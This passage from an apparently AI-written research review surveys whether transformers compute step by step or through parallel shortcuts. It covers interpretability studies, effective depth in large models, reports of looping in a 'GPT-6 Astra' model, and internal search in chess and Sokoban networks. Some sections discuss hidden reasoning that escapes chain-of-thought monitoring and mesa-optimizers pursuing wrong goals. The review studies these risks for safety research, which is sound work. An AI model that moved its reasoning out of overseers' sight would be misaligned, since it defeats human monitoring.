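Shuffling the steps probably made the sequential solution harder to learn. In the original order, each step can use the result the network stored at the end of the previous step. In a shuffled problem, a step may come before the value it depends on, and a position in GPT-2 cannot read later tokens. The network then has to leave the step unresolved until the matching variable appears, and combine the two there.

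More training data improved accuracy. Lin and colleagues tested a 24-layer network, pretrained on ordinary text, on five-step problems in which all four later steps subtracted a variable. It solved between 2% and 8% of them, depending on the order of the steps. Accuracy rose to about 25% with 50,000 templates for each problem length, and to about 45% with ten times as many five-step templates. They conclude that extra data does not fix the underlying flaw, but accuracy was still rising at the largest amount of data they tried.

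Large language models from 2024 made similar errors when they had to answer without written reasoning. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when both later steps subtracted a variable. It did better than that on nine-step problems without such subtractions, so the number of steps was not the main difficulty. A model that can sum signed numbers doesn't have to take nine steps in sequence.

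### A correct reasoner that BERT did not learn

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) had earlier distinguished what a network can represent from what it learns. It tested BERT, an early language model in which every position can read the whole input, on puzzles called SimpleLogic. Each puzzle lists facts about a person and rules such as "if smart and cautious, sad", and the network has to decide whether a given conclusion follows.

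The researchers proved that a BERT with n layers can solve every puzzle that takes up to n − 2 steps of reasoning. They also set the weights of a 12-layer BERT by hand. Its first layer parses the puzzle, and each later layer applies all the rules once to the facts established so far. This network solved every puzzle of up to ten steps using a small fraction of its parameters.

They then generated 560,000 puzzles of up to six steps, set some aside for testing and trained an ordinary 12-layer BERT on the rest. On new puzzles from the same generator, its accuracy was at least 95.5% at every number of steps. It scored 57.3%, where guessing gives about 50%, on six-step puzzles from a second generator, which chose which statements were true and then wrote rules to fit them. A network trained on puzzles from the second generator and tested on those from the first scored 53.0% at two steps but 69.2%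 at six, whereas a network that applied the rules one step at a time would not do worse on the shorter puzzles.

One clue the network used was the number of rules, because a conclusion is more likely to follow when there are more rules. When Zhang and colleagues removed most of this correlation from the training data, accuracy on the unfamiliar six-step puzzles rose from 57.3% to 68.1%. A network trained on both kinds of puzzle still scored only 55.2% on six-step puzzles from a slightly modified version of the second generator.

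As with the shuffled arithmetic, the network learned a statistical shortcut even though a step-by-step solution would have fit. The hand-built solution would also have had a lower error on the training task, so a preference among equally accurate solutions cannot explain why BERT did not learn it. A better explanation is that the shortcut is easier to learn, because combining many weak clues improves predictions from the start of training, while a chain of rules gives the right answer only once the whole chain works.

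### Networks that take one step per layer

Step-by-step computation appears on other tasks. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studies a six-layer network trained to find the path from the root of a 16-point tree to a chosen endpoint. It reports that the first layer joins the two ends of each link, and the other five climb from the endpoint towards the root, one level per layer. Causal scrubbing supported this account for paths of up to five links, recovering almost all of the network's performance.

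For longer paths, the network also climbed from several other points in parallel and joined the resulting stretches. When the researchers replaced the stored stretches with ones from other trees, performance did not change on paths of up to four links, changed very little at five, and fell on longer ones. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that transformers may have an inductive bias towards highly parallel strategies, but in their network the parallel stretches mattered only when a path was too long to climb one link at a time in the available layers. Doubling could have covered five links in three layers, so the network took more serial steps than necessary on the shorter paths. We would expect this if the network had limited depth but no preference for speed.

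### From heuristics to a general mechanism

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, followed a 12-layer network throughout training. Its inputs were 17-line programs, mostly assignments such as b = 8, q = b and z = q, and it had to output the value of a variable at the end of a chain of one to four steps. Other assignments in the program served as distractors.

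Training went through three phases. In the first 800 updates to the weights, the network learned only that the answer was a digit, and its accuracy was about 12%. It then learned to give the number on the first or second line of the program, which raised accuracy to 56% because long chains tended to start near the top. Between about 34,000 and 105,000 updates, it learned to trace the chains, and its accuracy exceeded 99.9%.

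To identify the mechanism, the researchers changed the number at the start of a chain and patched the altered values into the original run, one place at a time. The number moved along the chain through layers 6 to 9, with the first step in layers 6 and 7 and the second in layers 7 and 8. The last layers then carried it to the answer. One attention head took part in the second and third steps, so the network did not have a separate head for each. The evidence is weaker for four-step chains because the signal became hard to trace beyond the second assignment.

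Here training moved from a shallow rule to a deeper algorithm. The shallow rule was wrong almost half the time, so the change reduced the error and is not evidence about which of two equally accurate solutions training would favour. The old rule's survival is more informative. When the answer was on the first line, the finished network still copied the number straight to the end in its earliest layers, although the general mechanism could have handled those programs too. A preference for speed could preserve such a rule, but so could the lack of any pressure to remove it. Wu and colleagues describe the general mechanism as built on top of the heuristics, overriding them only when they would fail.

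### Two lookups in sequence

*How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used invented facts like those in Wang and colleagues' grokking experiments. An eight-layer network had to combine two facts, for example to find the birthplace of someone's wife. It first memorised its training examples, then learned to combine facts in new pairs if it had already seen those facts in other pairs. In a third stage, it could also handle pairs whose first fact it had seen only on its own.

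The researchers tested for two separate lookups by inserting internal values from one question into another. Suppose the network is computing the employer of Anna's teacher, and they insert the value that should represent Barack's wife. If the network then outputs the employer of Barack's wife, the value must represent the person rather than the whole question, and the second lookup must use it. The swap worked best in the middle layers, at the position of the first relation, and hardly ever worked during the memorisation stage.

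Even then, a readout could identify the intermediate person in 92% of cases. The information was available long before the network could use it, which is a reason to trust patching more than probing in the other studies too.

Including the individual facts as separate training examples made the network generalize much sooner, but it was not necessary. However, the network could use a fact in the second lookup only if some training questions had used that fact there too. Ye and colleagues explain this by saying that the network must learn the second lookup directly, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' observation that the upper layers need their own copy of the facts.

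With only two lookups, a step-by-step solution and a parallel one may need the same number of layers but can still differ in where the computation happens. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* is one of the papers that describe a construction that merges links between facts before applying them to the question. For longer chains, this construction would need a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the number of links. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) reports that the mechanism in its trained network did not match it.

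### Spare layers in a sorting network

In most of these experiments, the competing solutions differed in accuracy as well as depth. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, compared solutions that were equally accurate in training. They trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 numbers, which a single layer can do if it is wide enough, and varied only the initial weights between runs.

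Every network the researchers compared sorted its training data almost perfectly. When they removed the second attention stage, some networks performed as well as before, while the accuracy of others fell to about zero. Only some networks had therefore learned to depend on the spare stage. The researchers could steer a network towards either solution by changing the relative size of the initial weights in the two layers.

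A strict preference for low serial depth would have produced the one-stage solution every time, but the initial weights could have outweighed a weak preference. The one-stage solution also saved little depth, since the networks that learned it still appeared to use the feedforward stages of both layers.

The deeper solution could sort much longer lists, while the one-stage networks failed even on short lists of consecutive numbers, which almost never came up in training. On the related task of finding the smallest number in a list, however, the one-stage networks handled longer inputs better. Gatmiry and colleagues therefore found no general link between using fewer layers and generalizing better.

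### What goes with each outcome

The table sets out the evidence. "Serial steps" means the number of steps the sequential solution needs for the longest training problems. For Brinkmann and colleagues' network, it means the length of the longest path that fits.

| Study and task | Layers | Serial steps | How the researchers identified the algorithm | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
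| Li and colleagues: shuffled objects | 12 in the main model | 99 | Patching, probing, attention patterns | Doubling scan, sometimes after computing parity |
| Lin and colleagues: arithmetic in order | 12 | 5 | Patching, limited attention window | One step at a time |
| Lin and colleagues: arithmetic in varying order | 12 or 24 | 5 | Pattern of errors, patching | Sum of signed numbers |
| Zhang and colleagues: logic puzzles | 12 | 6 | Tests on differently generated puzzles | Statistical clues |
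| Brinkmann and colleagues: paths in a tree | 6 | 5 | Causal scrubbing, patching, probing | One level per layer, with parallel stretches for longer paths |
| Wu and colleagues: chains of variables | 12 | 4 | Patching | Heuristics, then tracing the chain |
| Ye and colleagues: combining two facts | 8 | 2 | Patching between questions | Memorised answers, then two lookups |
| Gatmiry and colleagues: sorting | 2 | 1 | Removing the second attention stage | One stage or two, depending on initial weights |

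Spare depth is associated with step-by-step computation but does not guarantee it. Every network in the table that took several steps in sequence had enough layers to do so. The only network that relied on an exact tree or scan throughout had far too few layers to solve its task step by step. The networks trained on logic puzzles and shuffled arithmetic also had more than enough layers, but they learned statistical shortcuts.

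Labels for intermediate states do not explain the difference. Li and colleagues scored the order after every move, giving their networks more guidance than any other study in the table, and those networks learned scans. Wu and colleagues' network learned to trace chains even though the answer did not reveal the intermediate variables. Brinkmann and colleagues' task provided some help of another kind. Their network had to predict every point on a path, so each training example included easy predictions near the endpoint as well as hard ones far from it.

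The order of the premises matters more, at least in arithmetic, where changing it was enough to make networks learn a faulty shortcut instead of a sequential solution. In Wu and colleagues' programs, too, every variable received its value before another line referred to it. But a fixed order is not essential. Brinkmann and colleagues shuffled the links of their trees in training, and their network still learned to climb them, perhaps because it did most of its computation at the last position, where it could attend to every link.

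More varied data can remove a shortcut or make the general solution harder to learn. The heuristics in the variable task failed on nearly half of the examples, which left a large error for the general mechanism to reduce. In arithmetic, the simple sequential rule no longer worked when the order varied, and the network did not learn the more complicated rule. Adding every possible order to the training set worsened performance in Lin and colleagues' early trials because the network soon overfitted.

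The results on arithmetic in calculation order and on shorter tree paths are the most relevant to the speed prior, because each network had room for both an accurate sequential solution and a shallower alternative. Both networks used the sequential solution. The sorting experiment gave mixed results. None of these studies found a network that had ample room for the sequential solution but reliably learned an exact shortcut instead, with the possible exception of Sesodia and colleagues' 32-layer network, which may have done its whole walk in a few late layers.

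### The missing experiment

No study appears to have tested one task at depths ranging from too few layers to plenty while controlling for learnability and weight sharing, but existing experiments cover parts of this range. At the shallow end, a three-layer network in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) solved every three-step chain but only 46.1% of four-step chains and 25.1% of five-step chains.

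*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) varied the number of layers in transformers trained to follow k links through a sequence. Each additional layer multiplied the number of links that a network could learn to follow, and the attention patterns in sufficiently deep networks matched a doubling circuit. Extra layers also improved performance when a network had overfitted at a given k. But if a network has fewer layers than links, a depth limit would also produce a doubling circuit.

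Some evidence suggests that networks use extra layers even when they could finish earlier. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) reports that transformers of different depths, trained on the same data, spread the same computation over all their layers once they had the minimum number needed. That pattern fits poorly with a penalty on each layer used. However, the comparison relied on the similarity of the layers' internal representations, and the task was not state tracking.

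Lin and colleagues compared networks with 12 and 24 layers only on shuffled problems, which neither network solved reliably. He and Wu compared ordinary and looped transformers, but they measured accuracy, which cannot show which algorithm a network learned.

A fuller experiment could train networks with 4 to 48 layers on shuffles of 12 moves and trace the algorithm at each depth. Below about 11 layers, only a parallel solution would fit. In the deeper networks, the researchers would first have to show that ordinary training can reach both the sequential solution and the tree, perhaps from different initial weights. They would also need to repeat the runs with looped layers, so that a step-by-step network no longer had to store its rule many times. If the tree still dominated at 48 layers under both conditions, neither too few layers nor the need to store repeated copies of the rule could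 explain its dominance.

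## Whether larger models use their extra depth

Developers publish families of similar large language models with different numbers of layers, which allows a rough version of the missing experiment. If training favours low serial depth, the deeper models in a family should complete their computation in about as many layers as the shallower ones and leave the remaining layers unused.

### Layers, width and data

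Larger models usually have more layers, more width and more training data. More layers allow longer chains of dependent steps. More width lets each layer do more work in parallel and store larger tables, but adds very little serial depth. More data gives training more chances to find a solution, especially for rare kinds of problem.

Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models have 28 layers at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, 48 at 14 billion and 64 at 32 billion. From the smallest of these models to the largest, the number of parameters grows about 21-fold, but the number of layers grows only 2.3-fold. The reasoning models that DeepSeek derived from them in 2025 have the same layer counts.

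The largest models have hardly become deeper since 2020. Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, put today's frontier models at around 100 layers, about the same as GPT-3, although developers have increased parameters and training data by orders of magnitude. Small models can be much shallower. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from 2026, has only 22 layers, which it runs twice, but its developers trained it on 28 trillion tokens, according to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka.

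Inputs have grown far more than depth, which makes the depth limit a better explanation for parallel algorithms in large models. The limit also applied to every model in which Li and colleagues found that size had little effect on the algorithm.

### Skipping layers in Llama

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured how much each layer of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 added to the running total, relative to the total's size, as the model processed ten grade-school maths problems. The additions became much smaller around the middle of the network and grew again only in the last few layers. Layers tended to cancel part of the total through most of the first half, then mostly reinforced it from about the middle onwards.

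The researchers then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the output of every later layer changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later layers a lot, while skipping one in the second half changed them little, although it affected the model's prediction just as much. The late layers thus seem to adjust the prediction independently instead of building on each other. When the researchers skipped layers only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens, skipping layers in the second half made almost no difference, except for a few at the very top.

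They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's output stage to the state after an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. The resulting predictions also began to converge on the final one around the middle of the network.

If a model solved problems in stages, the later stages would have to happen in later layers, and problems with more stages would use later layers. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of either. In one test, they replaced a token's internal state with an uninformative average at each layer in turn, to see up to which layer the model still needed it. In an arithmetic problem, all the tokens mattered equally until about the middle layer, including those needed only for the last steps. They also calculated the average position of the layers that mattered, which did not rise with the number of facts a question combined or with the difficulty rating of a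 maths problem, though they tested only 20 examples at each level.

In their last comparison, they trained linear maps to predict the state after each of the 48 layers of Qwen2.5 14B from the state after each of the 28 layers of the 1.5B model. If the larger model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, the states after those layers should have been hard to predict. Instead, layers matched best at the same relative depth, so the middle of one model corresponded to the middle of the other. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model does the same kind of computation in smaller steps.

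If training favored low serial depth, the first 28 layers of the larger model would instead match the smaller model's layers one for one, and the last 20 would be idle. Spreading the same work over 48 layers saves no serial steps.

How a model uses its layers also depends on its training. Csordás and colleagues trained networks with 244 million parameters from scratch on maths problems, and in all of them the later steps of a calculation used later layers. The effect was stronger in a looped design called MoEUT, and also when the networks were trained to predict only the answer and not the question. Most questions contain numbers that nobody could guess, and a network may use layers to estimate their probabilities. Training an existing Llama model further on the same problems mostly failed to produce this pattern. Ordinary transformers can therefore learn to place successive steps in successive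 layers, but training on general text may not lead them to do so.

### Effective depth from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, turned some of these observations into numbers that they could compare across models. They estimated effective depth as the layer at which one of three things happens: the additions turn from cancelling the running total to reinforcing it, the difference between the logit lens's prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum, or more than 30% of the top five tokens match. The table shows these layers for the chat versions of Qwen2.5 on grade-school maths:

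| Parameters | Layers | Additions start to reinforce | Difference falls below half | Top five tokens start to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 21 | 23 | 24 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 21 | 26 | 27 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 33 | 42 | 46 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 47 | 59 | 61 |

By the first measure, each model's effective depth is between 69% and 75% of its layers. The 32-billion-parameter model uses more than twice as many layers as the smallest one, though it also leaves more unused. A preference for using few layers fits these results less well than it fits Galanti and colleagues' results for image classifiers, where adding layers hardly changed the effective depth. These language model results don't rule out such a preference, because the larger models also predict text better, and a better solution may need more steps.

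The three measures give different estimates of how much depth goes unused. In the largest model, 17 layers come after the transition by the first measure but only three by the last. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. For one small reasoning model, the second measure put the transition at layer 2 on grade-school maths but at layers 21 and 25 on the other two test sets.

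Training a model to write long chains of thought did not increase its effective depth. On problems from a maths contest, the first measure gave 47 layers for both the 32-billion-parameter base model and DeepSeek's reasoning version of it. Harder tasks did not consistently change effective depth either. The chat model of that size had an effective depth of 44 layers on everyday sentence completion, 47 on grade-school maths and 44 on the contest. Hu and colleagues attribute the reasoning models' better results to longer written reasoning. If so, a harder problem may need only more written steps, not more layers per step.

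### How a serial chain can escape these tests

A layer that appears to refine an answer may still be part of a serial chain. Suppose a model needs 30 layers to compute a one-digit answer. After ten layers, it may already rank digits above all other tokens, and two of its top five tokens may match the top five after the last layer. That 40% overlap passes Hu and colleagues' threshold, even though the model needs the other 20 layers to determine which digit is right.

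The size of a change can be misleading too. Flipping a parity bit reverses the answer, but a network may store that bit in a tiny part of its internal state, so a measure of change across the whole state would be small even for a decisive step. The linear maps have the same weakness, because they can predict most of a layer's state accurately and still miss the part that contains a new intermediate result.

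Skipping a layer can also understate its importance if another layer can do the same job. The test on later tokens misses any chain of computation that runs entirely at one position, which is where Brinkmann and colleagues' path-finding network did most of its computation. Csordás and colleagues' test on the current token does cover such chains, so its result is stronger evidence. They also recorded the largest effect instead of the average, in case the model used its late layers only occasionally. But they used ten maths problems, so they could easily have missed a rare kind of computation.

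Effective depth can also overstate the number of serial steps a model performs, because 40 layers can all matter without forming a chain of 40 steps if many of them contribute independently. Effective depth is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on that number.

### Answers without written reasoning

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by measuring what a model achieves when it has to answer immediately. In 2024, such answers seemed to involve little step-by-step computation. In *LLMs Do Not Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning*, Yu probed a model's internal states during simple arithmetic and could not reliably find intermediate results, such as the result of the third step in a five-step problem. But Vegesna and Dahal cite a 2026 study by Gurnee and colleagues that found an internal workspace in which transformers chain reasoning across layers without writing anything.

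Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) measures what models can do without written reasoning. Redwood tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks of maths, coding, knowledge and other skills. A model's time horizon is the time people typically take for a task that the model gets right half the time. The best models had a horizon of roughly three minutes, and the horizon had doubled about once a year since 2019.

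Seven doublings are a 128-fold increase. Over the same period, depth only about doubled, from 48 layers in the largest GPT-2 to the roughly 100 that Vegesna and Dahal give for current models, so the number of layers cannot account for most of the progress. Wider models trained on more data evidently do much more with a similar number of layers, as we would expect if earlier models were limited by what training could find or by what their weights could store.

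However, a longer time horizon does not necessarily require more steps in sequence. People multiply large numbers one digit at a time, while a network can compute all the digit products at once. A task that takes a person three minutes may take a model only a few sequential steps if the model recognizes the problem or works on its parts in parallel. The progress could therefore come from better shortcuts, deeper reasoning, or both.

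Horizons also seem to follow perplexity, a more general measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among eight equally likely ones. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by an OpenAI team that includes chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports that lower perplexity in the base model improves reasoning without a chain of thought, as do some changes to the architecture. The team expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

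draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a LessWrong post from 5 December, collects further evidence of this relationship. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, it estimates a horizon of 25 minutes for an internal OpenAI model, with a range of 15 to 50 minutes. The difference from Redwood Research's three minutes may partly reflect different tests. Users cannot always switch off a model's reasoning, so the post counted any Claude answer with visible reasoning as wrong and excluded Claude models that reasoned on more than 10% of the questions.

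Perplexity depends on data, width and depth together, so its link with unwritten reasoning does not show the effect of depth alone. Looping would be more informative because it changes the number of serial steps.

### Recurrent depth in Astra and other models

On 1 September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, another name for looping, in GPT-6 Astra, which it was about to release. According to Hashim's *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt responded that, if the report was true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. The concern was that a model could do more of its reasoning where nobody can read it.

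Pachocki replied the next day that the computation graphs of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, are less than twice as deep as GPT-4's. Lü (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, explains this depth as the longest chain of steps that a model cannot run in parallel, or serial depth. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reported that OpenAI used looping for part of Astra's architecture and that, according to OpenAI researchers, the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki promised to share more details of the architecture later.

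OpenAI's researchers defended a limited use of looping but did not say how many passes or which layers it involved. A week later, Raschka (2026) still referred to "architecture rumors" in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, and in December draganover described Astra as "reportedly" looped.

Looping multiplies the depth limit, because a network's serial depth depends on how many times it applies a layer, whether or not the weights are new each time. With the width and input length used earlier, Sheffield and colleagues' formula gives 1,804 operations for 22 layers and 3,608 for the same layers run twice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this quantity opaque serial depth, because it counts the steps a model can take before it has to produce something people can read.

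The length of input a model can handle is still limited unless its number of passes grows with the input. If we assume GPT-4 has roughly 100 layers, then based on Pachocki's statement, Astra could have up to 200 applications of a layer. A sequential solution could then process 200 symbols instead of 100, still a tiny part of a million-token input. A parallel shortcut would gain much more. Merrill and Sabharwal measured about five layers per doubling of input length, so another 100 layers might allow 20 more doublings.

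Raschka argues that looping adds hidden computation just as extra layers do. Nanbeige's developers found that two passes through the model's 22 layers gave the best trade-off, while further passes brought hardly any improvement and made training much slower. This is evidence against the idea that ordinary language models are limited mainly by a lack of serial steps, although the model may not have learned to use the additional passes.

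Lü also quotes Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, who did not know whether Astra's written reasoning was much less informative than that of earlier models. He warned that many more loops would make it useless to monitor written reasoning. Vegesna and Dahal estimate that a written token carries about 17 bits of information, while the internal state that a loop can pass on holds around 100,000. Pachocki agreed that monitoring could become harder, but for reasons that do not depend on the architecture.

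Without written reasoning, Astra scored about 6.6 standard deviations above the trend for earlier models on one benchmark, according to Barlark. If looping caused the jump, serial depth was a constraint on the earlier models, as the depth-limit explanation predicts. But Astra presumably differs from its predecessors in other ways. It also looks typical in OpenAI's analysis, where the trend line includes Astra.

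OpenAI acknowledged in Astra's system card that the model's written reasoning also became harder to monitor. The Chinese outlet Jiqizhixin, introducing a translation of Raschka's article, notes that there is no evidence looping was responsible. Raschka suggests that chains of thought may instead be shorter because better models make fewer mistakes and need less backtracking. For example, OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar performance.

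### When unused layers cost accuracy

Unused layers are evidence of a speed prior only if leaving them unused doesn't hurt the model's performance, but in language models it seems to. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 base models and found that deeper models generally scored higher, even after accounting for other aspects of size.

Vegesna and Dahal came closer to a direct test by changing how deep networks train. One change adds layers partway through training, since networks tend to learn simple structure first and more complex structure later. The other counteracts the curse of depth by rescaling the running total at regular intervals and adding back the output of an earlier block.

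Together, these changes increased the number of layers that influenced the prediction, as measured with the logit lens. At 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, a standard transformer needed 1.6 times as much computation as the modified one to reach the same error. At a fixed width, language models that used the second change kept improving up to 128 layers. The standard networks had therefore lost accuracy by leaving layers idle, so the learnability view explains the idle layers better than a speed prior does.

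Deeper networks can also learn new behaviour. Vegesna and Dahal describe an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which simulated humanoids learned to move through a maze. With four layers the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the goal, and with 16 it walked upright. With 64 it collapsed against the maze wall, and with 256 it folded itself over the wall. Performance was still rising at 1,024 layers. Such gains would be less likely if training strongly favoured shallow computation, though these networks controlled simulated bodies rather than tracking symbols.

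Weight decay may also limit late layers' influence, even if training has no preference for speed. Because the running total grows from layer to layer, a late layer needs larger weights to change it by the same proportion. Csordás and colleagues point out that training could in principle increase those weights, but weight decay discourages it.

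## Whether learned shortcuts count against internal search

A model could run a short search in half its layers or use all of them to apply heuristics, so measuring how much depth it uses cannot establish whether it searches. The case against internal search therefore also requires that the preference for parallel heuristics extends beyond state tracking and that search is serial. Even if both are true, the worry about mesa-optimizers remains unless a model without internal search is unable to competently pursue the wrong goal.

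The closest published argument is a postscript to Beren's *Deconfusing direct vs amortised optimization*, a LessWrong post from the AI safety company Conjecture. Beren points out that today's networks have a forward pass of fixed length, no recurrence and no support for the branching computations of a tree search, and concludes that this makes it "quite challenging" to implement powerful mesa-optimizers inside them. Beren argues from the architecture, without mentioning state tracking, and expresses a good deal of uncertainty. One commenter still found the argument too confident, because the space of feed-forward networks is very large and nobody knows what a search routine requires.

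The argument is stronger if it relies on how training proceeds. A heuristic that is right slightly more often than chance lowers the error immediately. A search routine lowers it only when the parts that generate, evaluate and select candidates all work together. Heuristics therefore tend to come first, and each one removes some of the error that search could have removed. By the time the parts of a search routine exist, there may be little error left for them to reduce. This version does not need a speed prior, but it implies that training can still move on to a more general mechanism where heuristics leave a large error, as they did in Wu and colleagues' variable-tracing network.

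### Computing a plan or having learned it

Beren's post distinguishes two ways of arriving at a good action. Direct optimization works out the answer when the situation arises. Amortized optimization trains a function on many situations and their solutions, then applies the function to new ones. In simplified notation, with x for the situation, a for an action and V for how good the action is:

direct: a = the action with the highest V(x, a), computed anew for each x

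amortized: φ = the weights that minimize the average loss L(a\*, f_φ(x)), computed once in training, after which a = f_φ(x)

Here a\* is a good action from the training data. Training takes a lot of compute, but that compute is spread over all later uses, which is where the word "amortized" comes from.

A commenter on the post gives an example from language models. A developer can generate many answers to each question and keep the one a reward model scores highest, which is direct optimization, or train the model until its first answer scores well, which is amortized optimization.

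Beren expects direct and amortized optimizers to differ in safety. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can behave in ways unrelated to its past behaviour. An amortized optimizer can only generalize from its data, so it should mostly stay close to its past behaviour. Another commenter objected that almost anything can be described as modelling a distribution, so that label does not make a system benign.

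The worry about mesa-optimizers is that training a network to give amortized answers might produce a direct optimizer inside it, because for some problems the best way to predict the solution may be to solve the problem.

### Rules of thumb in arithmetic and Othello

There is good evidence that language models do simple arithmetic without a general algorithm. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined four models on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the feedforward layers in the second half of the network build the answer. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for high accuracy.

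The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Other rules depend on things like whether the first number is even. Each rule raises the score of 158 only slightly, but together they give it the highest score.

To test this account, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that followed one type of rule. On problems covered by that rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%. It fell less on other problems. They also used the numbers in each problem to predict which neurons mattered for it. Switching those off lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons with unrelated rules. In the earliest published training snapshot of Pythia-6.9B that could do arithmetic well, the rules were already the main mechanism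 for solving problems.

Subtracting three-digit numbers column by column takes three dependent steps, and the model has 32 layers, so limited depth does not explain this result. How numbers are tokenized may explain part of it, since these models receive a number such as 226 as a single token rather than as separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that process digits separately may work differently. The rules also produce mistakes, so training did not select them over an equally accurate algorithm.

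*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) reports something similar for an eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters, which predicts legal moves in the board game Othello from only the list of moves so far. Othello has 1,036 local patterns of pieces that make some move legal, and single neurons in three of the layers detected about 75% of these almost perfectly. Other neurons tracked how far the game had progressed. The researchers could not rule out a compact algorithm alongside these rules, but their best guess was that there wasn't one.

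Comments under the post suggest two reasons why the learned shortcuts may be only weak evidence against internal search. First, working out the board one move at a time takes up to 60 steps, so an eight-layer network has to use another method. Second, a parallel algorithm can look like a set of unrelated rules. If a programmer took a loop that checks every square and ran all its checks at once, an observer would see many small local computations and no sign of the loop.

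Both studies show networks relying on parallel heuristics, but neither task requires search. The numbers in a subtraction determine the answer, and the past moves in Othello determine which moves are legal. A better test would use a task in which looking ahead improves the output.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a network with a tree search. The network suggests moves, the search explores them, and training then teaches the network to predict how often the search visited each move. This is a pure form of amortized optimization, because the network learns to predict the result of a search without running it. If amortization left no room for internal look-ahead, we would expect to find none in this network.

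In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a chess network without its tree search. The network has 15 layers and treats each of the 64 squares as a token. They thought it plausible that the network had learned heuristics, partly because of Veit and colleagues' finding about short paths in residual networks. From 900,000 puzzles they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4, so the first move loses a knight for nothing unless the third follows.

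The researchers replaced the network's values at one square with values from a slightly altered position. In layer 10, doing this at the destination of the third move reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The average reduction for the most sensitive of the other squares was 0.55.

They also found an attention head that carries information from the destination square of the third move to that of the first. Setting the weight for this link to zero had a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 weights for the same board position to zero at once. A simple readout predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

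Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead rather than search because they followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this on 609 puzzles with two good first moves that the network rated about equally. Disrupting the third move of one line often raised the odds of the other line's first move, as we would expect if the network compares the two lines.

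Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though those of the seventh were faint. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified seems to bring back information from the fifth move as well as the third. If so, the network does not need a separate layer for each move it looks ahead. Cruz could not determine whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

Look-ahead and heuristics can also coexist, and the heuristics sometimes determine the final move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines 8,648 puzzles that the network solved in some middle layer but got wrong in its final output. The signs of look-ahead were much the same as in puzzles it solved, but the last layers favoured safe, quiet moves, while the right move was usually a sacrifice. Steering the network away from this preference led it to solve 71.7% of the puzzles. An observer who saw only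 the final moves would have wrongly concluded that the network relied on heuristics and never found the winning line.

### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The most closely studied Sokoban network runs its three layers three times before each move and carries its internal state over to the next. It learned by trial and error, without a built-in model of the game or a built-in planning routine.

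Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained readouts to predict, for every square, from which direction the agent would next enter it and in which direction a box would next leave it. Together, the predictions traced out routes from boxes to targets. The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the internal state to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as chosen. The table shows how often the network solved the level by the long route, in percent:

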